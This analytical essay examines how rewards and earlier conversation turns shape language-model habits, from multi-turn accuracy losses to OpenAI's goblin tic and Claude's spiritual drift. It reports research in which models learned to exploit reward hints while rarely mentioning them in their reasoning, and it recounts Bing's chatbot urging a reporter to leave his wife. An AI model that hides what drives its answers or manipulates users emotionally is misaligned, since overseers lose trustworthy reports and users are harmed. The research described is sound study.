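Experiments on repetition suggest that language models do overreact. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated a sentence many times in a model's input and measured the probability the model gave another copy. The probability tended to rise with each repetition, and rose more for sentences that were probable to begin with. The effect appeared even with strings of random words.

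The urn behaves similarly at first, since ten habit replies in a row would raise the chance of an eleventh from 10% to 55%. But human writers rarely repeat a sentence ten times, so the training text does little to justify such a high chance of another repeat. Xu and colleagues wrote the repetitions themselves, so their experiment directly tests how a model reacts to its input. It doesn't measure how often a model would start such a loop, and an exact copy is much narrower than a habit of style.

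### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The best-known studies of long conversations measure correctness rather than style. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. One problem was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time.

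A small language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Each conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The instructions covered programming, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. Laban and colleagues ran each one ten times on 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

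When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance was 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. Models given all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. Length alone doesn't explain it either. Two models translated a document a few sentences at a time about as well as they did with the whole text, presumably because new sentences didn't require them to revise earlier translations.

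Most of the fall came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared the scores of the ten runs for each instruction. The 90th percentile, which measures how well a model does when things go well, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose by 112%. So a model that could solve a problem sometimes did and sometimes didn't, depending on how the conversation went. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the choice of tokens, still left a gap of about 30 points in the two models tested, because one different word early on can change everything after it.

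The urn produces this kind of spread, but its average doesn't fall. The average can fall here because a wrong early answer hurts more than a right one helps, and a right one ends the conversation anyway.

### First attempts made early and late

Laban and colleagues also grouped the programming and arithmetic conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model answering early has to fill gaps with assumptions, which it then keeps even when the user's later messages contradict them.

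This comparison is correlational because nobody controlled when the models answered, so the conversations with early answers may have involved different problems or different models. The pattern also isn't uniform. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when its first attempt came in the fourth fifth of the conversation and 50.2 when it came in the last fifth. The counting may also be flawed, because a correct answer ended the conversation. If progress was measured as a share of the turns that took place, a correct first attempt would always count as late.

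Other observations fit the explanation better. In three of four tasks, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the complete instruction, but later attempts grew, and the final ones were 20–300% longer than single-turn answers. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. We'd expect this if models patch an old answer instead of writing a new one.

In another version, the user restated every piece in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when the same pieces came in a single message with no conversation before it. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier turns must have lowered the score. This comparison can't separate the effect of the user's earlier messages from the effect of the model's.

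### Erasing the model's earlier replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's own earlier replies from the effect of the user's messages. They ran the same kind of conversation with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then kept the user messages the same, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. If a model's own earlier replies had led it astray, the new last reply should be better.

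Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores slightly, by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations. The shorter text might have explained the gain, so a second version repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In 264 conversations tested with both versions, the short one raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068, so length made almost no difference.

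An average this small may come from large effects that cancel out, because earlier replies can also contain useful work or a question that the user's next message answers. To look for harmful replies, Li, Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-turn version and erased one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one erasure improved the result, although most erasures changed nothing.

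The 63.7% probably overestimates how often a model's own words caused the failure. All of these conversations had gone badly, and for tasks scored as right or wrong, a second try at a failed problem can only match or improve the score. With about six tries per conversation, some would succeed by luck. A fairer comparison would rerun the same conversations the same number of times with nothing erased.

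Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found similar problems in real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for t-SNE when its earlier reply was in the input, but wrote correct code without that reply.

The paper tested four models, including GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave results as good as the full history or better, and made new replies about 25% shorter. When models could see the full text of their earlier replies, they tended to go over them again instead of dealing with the new request. Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on style, because a summary keeps the content of the Assistant's replies but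 removes their style.

Removing all the earlier replies made quality slightly worse, and removing the user's messages too made it much worse. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the recorded conversations, so a different model had often written them. A model apparently uses the Assistant's lines as a guide to what comes next no matter who wrote them, as we'd expect of something trained to continue documents.

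Conditioning on earlier turns therefore does change replies, but in the experiment with the cleanest design its average effect on accuracy was small, so the rewards used in training may also explain some of the change.

### Do rewards teach models to answer too soon?

Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing also applies to asking questions. If a reply is scored before the user can answer, asking "How fast do the snowballs melt?" earns no more than saying "I don't know". Human conversation doesn't seem to be the reason models ask so few questions. Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs that found people 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions.

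Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, tested this by training two Qwen models on mathematical problems. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. The other also included problems with one or two facts removed, and rewarded replies to these that asked for information, discussed the problem, hedged or declined to answer. The models gave direct answers to incomplete problems more often after the first version than before training, and less often after the second.

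Yet both versions improved accuracy when the facts arrived over several turns. The larger model scored 35.4% before training, 47.2% after rewards for answers alone and 55.4% when asking could also earn a reward. So answer-only rewards did make the model more hasty, but they also made it better at mathematics, and the second effect was larger. (*ICPO* advertises a 75% gain over answer-only training. Its own figures give about 75% over the untrained models and about 22% over answer-only training.)

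Part of the remaining gain may not come from asking questions, since training methods that only keep a model's replies more varied raised the same score to as much as 51.6%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, varied the reward more finely. The model received one reward at the end of each conversation. In most conversations, it eventually received all the facts and earned 1 for a correct answer. In the rest, the program withheld some facts, and the model earned 1 for abstaining. The table gives results for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. "Accuracy kept" is its accuracy when the facts arrive in pieces, as a percentage of its accuracy when the same facts arrive all at once. "Abstains" is how often it abstained when it didn't yet have enough facts to answer.

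| Training | Accuracy kept | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| Rewards for answers only | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% of conversations reward abstaining | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

The trained versions differed only in their mix of rewards, so this is good evidence that rewards control how readily a model answers. Very few conversations were enough to teach the model to abstain, and training on too many made it abstain most of the time.

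The second row also complicates the usual explanation, which is that training rewards one reply at a time. Here the reward came at the end of a conversation, but the model still became less willing to abstain, because abstaining never increased the reward. A reward for the whole conversation encourages questions only if asking them leads to a higher reward, and in these conversations the model received the missing facts whether or not it asked for them.

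Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, describe a score that does depend on asking. The user has one of several hidden intentions, and a conversation earns

U − C − P,

where U is 1 if the model settles on the right intention and 0 otherwise, C is a cost that grows with the number of tokens the model writes, and P adds up penalties, for example for questions that don't help. A model that guesses loses U too often, and one that keeps asking loses through C and P. They use this score to test models rather than train them.

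Training without any reward can also teach models not to answer early. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models on example conversations in which the assistant waited for all the facts before answering. They then trained each model to match the probabilities its original version assigned to the final answer when all the facts came in one message. On arithmetic, this closed 75–100% of the gap for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

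The models must therefore have had the ability already. Chen and colleagues attribute the models' early answers to training that rewards the next turn, but they take this explanation from earlier work. Their results don't test it, because training a model to wait would help even if the early answers had another cause, such as example replies that always answered at once.

### Giving the same wrong answer five times

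A related complaint is that a model told to try again gives the same answer. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model by rewarding single answers to math problems, then gave it up to five attempts at each problem. In about 70% of the problems it failed, all five answers were identical. They also compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of new answers fell in every case, from 78.0% to 65.7% for one large model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a small one.

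It would be natural to conclude that the model is copying itself. But Liu and colleagues point out that reward training concentrates probability on a few answers, and that this alone produces repetition. If q(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x, two independent attempts match with probability

Σ q(y|x)²,

summed over all answers. A model that gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, and pays no attention to what it said before, would give it five times out of five in 59% of cases.

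We can tell the explanations apart by asking the question once in each of five new conversations. If the answers agree as often as they do within one conversation, the earlier replies aren't needed to explain the repetition. If they agree less often, the model is probably copying its earlier replies. We can test compliments the same way. If they are as common in first replies as in twentieth replies, the habit hasn't grown with the conversation, even if the user took a while to notice it.

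Single-turn training had not rewarded the model for using feedback that its last answer was wrong. To reduce repeated answers, Liu and colleagues changed the training so that the model received the message "try again" after each wrong answer and made another attempt. Correct answers earned a smaller reward the later they came, and repeated answers were penalized. This raised success over several turns by up to 14% compared with single-turn training.

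### Frontier models in 2026

Most of these training experiments used small models, and the 15 models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier, so there is less evidence about the strongest current models. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, the fall in performance varied with the task and the model, and a model's single-turn score didn't predict how well it performed when instructions were given in pieces.

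*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 configurations of recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one dialogue, the user mentions early on that her couch is covered in cat hair. More than 40 turns later she asks which flowers to buy, and the model has to avoid suggesting lilies, which poison cats. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses.

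That figure shows that frontier models can still fail in long conversations, but it doesn't show that length causes the failures. The test has no single-turn version for comparison. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, and some tasks have more than a hundred requirements, where missing one is enough to fail.

Many of the failures also look like forgetting, which can be explained without the model's own replies or its rewards. Laban and colleagues saw something similar in summaries written after eight turns, where about 20% of the citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. If forgetting is the cause, repeating the fact about the cat just before the question should fix the answer, even with the earlier replies left in place.

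### Bing's long chats

The best-known case of a chatbot changing over a long conversation is from February 2023, when Microsoft released a chat version of its search engine Bing to a limited group of users. It was useful in short exchanges, but in some long ones its replies became hostile or emotional. In a conversation of about two hours with Kevin Roose, a reporter for The New York Times, it wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

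On February 15, the day before the newspaper published that conversation, Microsoft posted *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The post said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies in a tone Microsoft didn't intend. Microsoft's explanation was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes answered in the user's tone. Two days later, the company limited sessions to five turns.

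Both reasons concern the text the model was continuing, and neither involves rewards. They are plausible, but Microsoft published no experiment testing them. The five-turn limit couldn't show which was right, because it removed the user's messages and the model's replies together. Roose had also asked the chatbot about its hidden desires before it declared its love, which moved the conversation towards that subject.

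If Roose's tone caused the change, asking the same questions in neutral wording should have kept the replies calm. If the model's own earlier replies caused it, replacing them with bland ones should have kept the later ones calm, even with Roose's wording unchanged. The model may instead have begun to write a different character, in which case many traits should have changed at once, including ones nobody had brought up. A reward could have caused the change only if hostile replies had scored well, which seems unlikely. It is more likely that training had covered few conversations like this one and so left the base model's habits in place.

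The urn is a reason to be careful with cases like this. Even if imitation doesn't change the average, a few conversations will go far in one direction, and those are the ones people publish.

### Two Claude models talking to each other

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on tests of the models, describes a more regular kind of drift. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk with little or no instruction. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies nearly always turned to philosophy and their own consciousness. They then moved to gratitude and spiritual themes, and many of the conversations ended in emoji, Sanskrit words or almost empty messages.

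Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The behavior also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations in which the model had a specific task or role. Anthropic has continued to track unprompted spiritual talk in system cards for later models.

Almost all of these conversations went in the same direction. Imitation alone, as in the urn model, would have sent them in different directions, so something must have favored the shared direction at every turn.

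Reward training could have caused the drift that appears when two copies of a model talk to each other. If graders slightly preferred warm, appreciative replies, each copy would answer the other's warmth with a little more. A person planning a party would eventually change the subject, perhaps to the cake, but the two copies share the same habit. If this explanation is right, the drift should be weaker in a version of the model from before reward training, and should slow down if one copy is replaced by a person or by a model trained on different rewards. The explanation accounts better for the copies' gratitude than for their use of Sanskrit.

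Another possible explanation is the training text, in which conversations between people often end in thanks and stories about two AIs left alone together often have them discuss consciousness. Two models with no task and no way to leave might keep writing the end of such a conversation. If so, a base model continuing the same transcript should drift towards similar themes, and so should chat models from other developers.

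The drift may also come from the Assistant's character. Anthropic trains Claude to be curious, open and kind, and two copies with that character and no task might well end up expressing awe at the universe. If so, two copies told to play bored accountants should end up talking about something other than cosmic unity, even though they have the same parameters, shaped by the same rewards.

The system card doesn't report these comparisons. The 13% figure suggests that a task reduces the drift but doesn't always prevent it, which is consistent with all three explanations.

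## How can one show that a score produced a habit?

Anthropic's report did not determine what caused the drift between two Claude models. OpenAI published more evidence about a much smaller habit. From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors, whatever the subject. A user's post, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* (2026), quoted it as writing "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

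OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a playful personality. That claim requires showing that the habit grew, that the reward favored it, and that it wouldn't have grown without the reward. The evidence for the first two is good, but OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the reward, which would test the third.

### Counting goblins

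After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked that the search include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Someone who counts hundreds of words will find a few whose use has risen sharply by chance. Here the suspicion came before the count, and users noticed the creatures independently, so the rise was probably real. The timing suggests that something about the new model caused it, but the new model differs from the old one in many ways.

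A count of how often a model uses the word "goblin" also includes replies to people who wanted to talk about goblins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the reply needs to communicate, and recommends comparing it with writing for similar purposes and audiences. OpenAI later made a similar distinction, classing "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but finding that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

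Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in replies from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI argues that if the word had just become popular online, the model's use of it would have spread more evenly across settings. That is reasonable, but the Nerdy setting differed from the others in more than its reward. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which OpenAI says partly explained the style. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games.

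An increase from one model to the next is harder to attribute to the prompt or the users. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news report on OpenAI's post, goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If the prompt and the users stayed much the same, the increase must have come from a change in the model.

### Did the reward favor the word?

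OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies containing neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because replies with either word scored higher on it in 76.2% of the datasets.

Holding the prompt fixed matters because rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. But two replies to the same prompt can still differ in several ways. Suppose one reply to a question about a slow website blames "a caching goblin" and another says the cache has the wrong settings. If the goblin reply scores higher, the judge may have rewarded the mention of a goblin, the humor, or a clearer explanation later in the reply.

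By the covariance rule, training would make the word more common in all three cases, but the right fix depends on which case it is. If the reward favored jokes in general, it would still favor the next stock joke after every mention of goblins was removed from the data.

The 76.2% also counts datasets and doesn't measure how large the differences were. A large disadvantage in a minority of datasets, or the other rewards the model was trained on, could outweigh a small advantage in the majority. We can't calculate how much the word should have spread without knowing the size of the differences and the strength of the KL penalty.

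### How the goblins got out

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions in both conditions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from replies with the prompt to replies without it.

The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this transfer. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt changes nothing under any other. The transfer has to come from the network, which uses one set of parameters for every prompt. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls complete isolation of a personality in such a model "a product fantasy".

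We'd expect a shared change to produce equal relative growth. If an update adds the same amount to the log-probability of "goblin" under every prompt, it multiplies the word's frequency by the same factor. For example, the frequency might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 under the Nerdy prompt, and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 without it. But another reward that gave higher scores to mentions of creatures under every prompt would produce the same two curves, and OpenAI doesn't say that it ruled this out.

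The habit also varied more between personalities in the finished products than the curves suggest. PC Gamer reports that mentions rose 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two released models in everyday use, so later training or different users may account for the gap.

OpenAI describes a second way the habit develops, through training data. The reward makes the word "goblin" more common in the model's replies, developers reuse some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them makes the word even more likely. A search of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

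GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting. This fits the loop. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may also have been trained on the Nerdy reward, and the post doesn't say how much the examples and the reward each contributed. If the examples contributed most, GPT-5.5 picked up the habit mainly by being trained for log-likelihood, and the reward had its effect mainly through an earlier model.

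### What the remedy can tell us

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring it would have reduced mentions regardless of what had caused the habit. If all of Nerdy's users had switched to other settings and seen them at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. Doing both is sensible if the aim is to get rid of goblins, but it makes a poor experiment, because if the goblins disappeared, no one could tell which change had worked.

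GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. PC Gamer compares this to a band aid, which is fair, since the instruction changes the model's input but not its parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can compare the same model with and without it. That comparison would measure the effect of the instruction but would not show whether the reward produced the habit.

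### Why goblins at all?

Within hours of the post, krackers, a commenter in a Hacker News thread copied by the site frontpage, asked why training for a nerdy personality had rewarded mentions of goblins. If the reward came from another language model, krackers wrote, OpenAI had only moved the question to that model.

The reward also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from, because it selects among things the model already writes. The model's initial tendency to mention them could have been weak. In one book-review task in *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for sampling particular kinds of text, the probability of a text containing "goblin" was about 1 in 9,000. At that rate, a training run that samples 100,000 replies would include about 11 containing the word, enough for a reward to start reinforcing.

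To explain the judge's scores, another commenter guessed that people associate both nerds and goblins with fantasy. OpenAI could test this by putting different words into the same sentence and scoring each version. If "goblin", "dragon" and "wizard" all raised the score and "raccoon" didn't, that would support the guess. The pigeons on OpenAI's list count against it, unless they have another cause.

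All the evidence about the reward comes from OpenAI, which hasn't released the reward, the replies or the training data. News reports repeat the company's figures without checking them. The account is still fairly credible, because it describes the company's own mistake and users had already reported the creatures in ChatGPT's replies. However, outsiders can confirm only what ChatGPT wrote.

*The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the episode the cleanest evidence yet of a narrow reward affecting unrelated behavior. I think "cleanest" is too strong without a training run that left out the reward. The post argues more convincingly that OpenAI caught the habit because anyone can search for a noun. A change in how confident a model sounds, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, would be much harder to notice.

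### Editing a reply and scoring it again

To test whether the word "goblin" itself raised a reply's score, one can replace "a caching goblin" with "a caching fault", change nothing else, and score both versions. This is a stronger test than comparing two separate replies. If the goblin version scores higher by Δ, the formula predicts that training multiplies its odds relative to the other version by exp(Δ/β). Because the rewriter may accidentally change other things, one can compare two rewrites with each other, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for length, lists and other features.

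This kind of test still requires a person to think of what to test for, such as goblins. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest what to test. It reads a prompt and two replies and names specific behaviors that might explain why a reward model scored one reply higher. Another language model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the score rises after the addition and falls after the removal. The researchers used the results to train the first model toward explanations that pass.

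On one reward model, 48.44% of the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35.57% of GPT-4o's. The best explainer's pass rate was 32.33% before it learned from the tests. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. More than half of the best explainer's suggestions still failed, though some of these may be good explanations with clumsy edits.

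The explainer's suggestions were much better at predicting which reply had scored higher, with 91.56% accuracy. This gap suggests that an explanation can predict scores well without identifying what caused them. For example, the explanation that a reward model favors warm replies may predict its choices well because warm replies are usually also thorough, even if adding warmth to a reply doesn't raise its score.

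He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for preferences that had little to do with quality. One reward model seemed to favor assertive wording, which they illustrate with "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". After they retrained it on examples targeting six such preferences, its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.22 to 78.70. Retraining it instead on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.22, so most of the improvement came from more data.

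Editing replies and comparing their scores shows what a reward model favors, but it can't show that a chat model learned that preference. The chat model may never have written replies with the favored features during training, or another reward may have outweighed this one.

### Training again without the reward

The most direct way to find out what a reward did is an ablation, which means training the model again without that reward and keeping everything else the same. Lamparth and colleagues did this with the length penalty, and Li, Chen and colleagues did something similar with the share of conversations that rewarded abstaining. Their experiments therefore support firmer claims about cause than OpenAI's accounts of goblins and flattery do.

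For GPT-5.5, an ablation would need four versions, because OpenAI suspected both the reward and the example replies. One version would have both the Nerdy reward and the unfiltered examples, two would have one each, and the last would have neither. If goblins appeared in the version with only the examples, that would show that the examples can produce the habit by themselves. If goblins also appeared in the version with neither, OpenAI's explanation would be incomplete.

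*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses random rewards as a control. Its four training runs have the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware, and differ only in their rewards. In one run, the rewards are random numbers. The paper includes this run because random rewards had produced most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in earlier work on the same family of models. Training can bring out something the model was already inclined to do, whatever the reward measures. So if a behavior changes as much with random rewards as with real ones, the researchers withdraw the claim that the real reward caused the change.

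In the goblin case, this control would show whether the reward favored creatures or training amplified any vivid phrase the model already tended to use.

If an ablation compares only one training run with the reward and one without it, researchers can't tell how much the results vary by chance. Using the same seed doesn't fix this, since a small change in the reward soon leads to different replies. Rewards also interact, so if the Nerdy reward had been offsetting another one that favored plain prose, removing the Nerdy reward might make replies plainer than they were before training. A full run of a large commercial model is also expensive, so developers are likely to test a smaller model or a short stretch of training, where the habit may not have time to appear.

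### Following the habit through training

Another method takes fewer resources because it uses checkpoints, which are versions of the model that the developer saved during training. Researchers give the same prompts to the base model, the model after training on example replies, and several versions from reinforcement learning, then count how often the habit appears in each. OpenAI's two curves, with and without the Nerdy prompt, are a comparison of this kind.

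Checkpoints show when a habit grew. If goblins were already common in the model's replies before reinforcement learning began, no reward from that stage could have introduced them. But several rewards usually act at once, so a rise during reinforcement learning doesn't identify the reward responsible. To find it, a developer can continue training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the suspected reward and once without it. This ablation avoids repeating the earlier training.

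Rare habits are hard to count. If the word "goblin" appears in 1 reply in 9,000, a sample of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of containing none, and one would need about 90,000 replies to expect ten. It is easier to take a fixed set of sentences with and without "goblin" and calculate the log-likelihood of each under every checkpoint. A steady rise in the log-likelihood of the "goblin" sentences relative to the others would reveal the habit long before the word appeared in a sample.

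Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use checkpoints to look for habits that nobody has named. Their program, Obj-Disco, approximates a reward with a short list of weighted objectives in plain language. A language model compares replies to the same prompts across checkpoints and suggests objectives. The program picks the one that most reduces the error in predicting the reward, then concentrates on the prompts where its predictions are still worst. It keeps an objective only if LLM judges can score replies on it consistently and the scores follow a smooth trend over training.

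To test a list, the researchers trained a new policy on it and scored that policy with the original reward. It consistently earned over 90% of what the original policy had. But two policies can earn the same reward in different ways, so a high percentage doesn't show that the new policy replies like the original. When people saw a reply from the original policy and picked the most similar of four others, they chose the reply from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time. They chose the starting model's reply 20.6% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

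Obj-Disco did better at finding something developers might have missed. In one trial with a public reward model for helpfulness, it listed more specific advice (with a weight of 0.35) and longer replies (0.27), but also greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). According to an LLM judge, it listed a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. Asking a language model for the whole list at once never found one, and a fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance found one in 44.1% of trials. With only the first and last checkpoints, the program caught the problem in one of four trials, compared with three of four when it also had the ones in between.

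I doubt Obj-Disco would have found the goblins. It looks for objectives that reduce the average error across many replies, and a word that appears once in thousands of replies barely affects that average. It also needs the rewards and the checkpoints, which only OpenAI has for ChatGPT.

### A reward that fits every model

Someone without access to the rewards might try to work them out from the model's probabilities. The formula for the best policy allows this. Start with

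π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

divide both sides by π_ref(y|x), take logarithms, and multiply by β. Rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it doesn't affect comparisons between replies to that prompt. The rest is the implicit reward.

Suppose a reply has a probability of 1% under the starting model and 8% after training, with β = 0.1. Its implicit reward is 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21. The other replies' combined probability falls from 99% to 92%, and if each falls by the same proportion, each has an implicit reward of about −0.007. The difference is about 0.215, so by the Bradley–Terry formula a judge with those rewards would choose the reply that became more common about 55% of the time. If a preference produced the habit, a slight one would have been enough.

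The calculation can't tell us whether one did. Take any two models that can write the same replies, call one of them π_ref and the other π, and define

r̂(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

When r̂ is put into the formula for the best policy, the exponential becomes π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and multiplying by π_ref(y|x) gives π(y|x). These probabilities already add up to 1, so Z(x) is 1 and π is exactly the best policy for r̂, however π was produced.

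For example, suppose someone adds random numbers to a model's parameters, and the probability of a reply that mentions a goblin happens to rise from 1% to 8%. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward of that reply is again 0.21, although there was no reward and no training. The scale is also arbitrary, since β = 1 would give 2.08 for the same two models. So saying that a model writes about goblins because goblins have a high implicit reward means only that it writes about them more than the starting model did.

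The explanation becomes testable when someone measures the reward separately, because the implicit reward fits any observed change. Suppose the developer used β = 0.1, and the reward model scores the reply with the goblin 0.2 higher than the alternatives. The formula then predicts that the odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, which takes the reply from 1% to about 7%. An observed rate of 8% would be close to that prediction. If the measured difference were only 0.02, the formula would predict 1.2%, and most of the rise to 8% would need another cause.

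A claim about the form of the implicit reward can also be wrong. Obj-Disco assumes that a few objectives will predict rewards across thousands of prompts, which could be false for some rewards.

### Can we ask the model?

A model can produce a fluent account of its behavior from whatever role it has been given, so asking ChatGPT why it keeps mentioning goblins, though simpler, may not reveal the cause. A commenter in the thread on frontpage was scornful of such explanations, remarking that a model told it's a mushroom would consider how its mycelium might be causing the goblins.

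However, models can sometimes describe their trained habits. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices between a safe option and a gamble, where the answer was always the riskier option. The training examples never described this behavior, but afterwards the model described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. Another model they trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

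They also trained models to behave differently when a trigger appeared in the prompt, much as the Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. The models could sometimes report that their behavior depended on a trigger, but by default they couldn't state what the trigger was. It may therefore be easier for a model to report that it takes risks than to report when or why it does.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues tested more detailed reports in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned models to choose between things such as apartments or loans using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The models could then report roughly how much weight they gave each attribute, and further training made these reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from what people usually want in an apartment.

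These experiments don't show that a model can identify the score responsible for a habit. The models learned from example replies, and a preference for risk looks the same in a model's behavior whether it came from examples or from a reward.

In tests where researchers know what caused a model's answer, the model's explanation often leaves that cause out. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

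The same paper trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases. The researchers knew which reward had produced the habit, but someone who relied on the models' stated reasoning would almost never have found it.

A model can also explain its answer the way a person would, even when it reached that answer differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

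A model's explanation of its own habit is therefore a source of hypotheses, which can be checked like any others. It also helps to ask a copy of the model from before the training that is thought to have produced the habit. If that copy gives the same explanation for mentioning goblins when it doesn't yet mention them, the explanation can't be a report of what the training did.

Asking a model about the goblins may no longer be a useful test. OpenAI's explanation has been public since April 2026, so a model trained on more recent text could give the right answer by repeating the company's post.

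## Is the model trying to get a high score?

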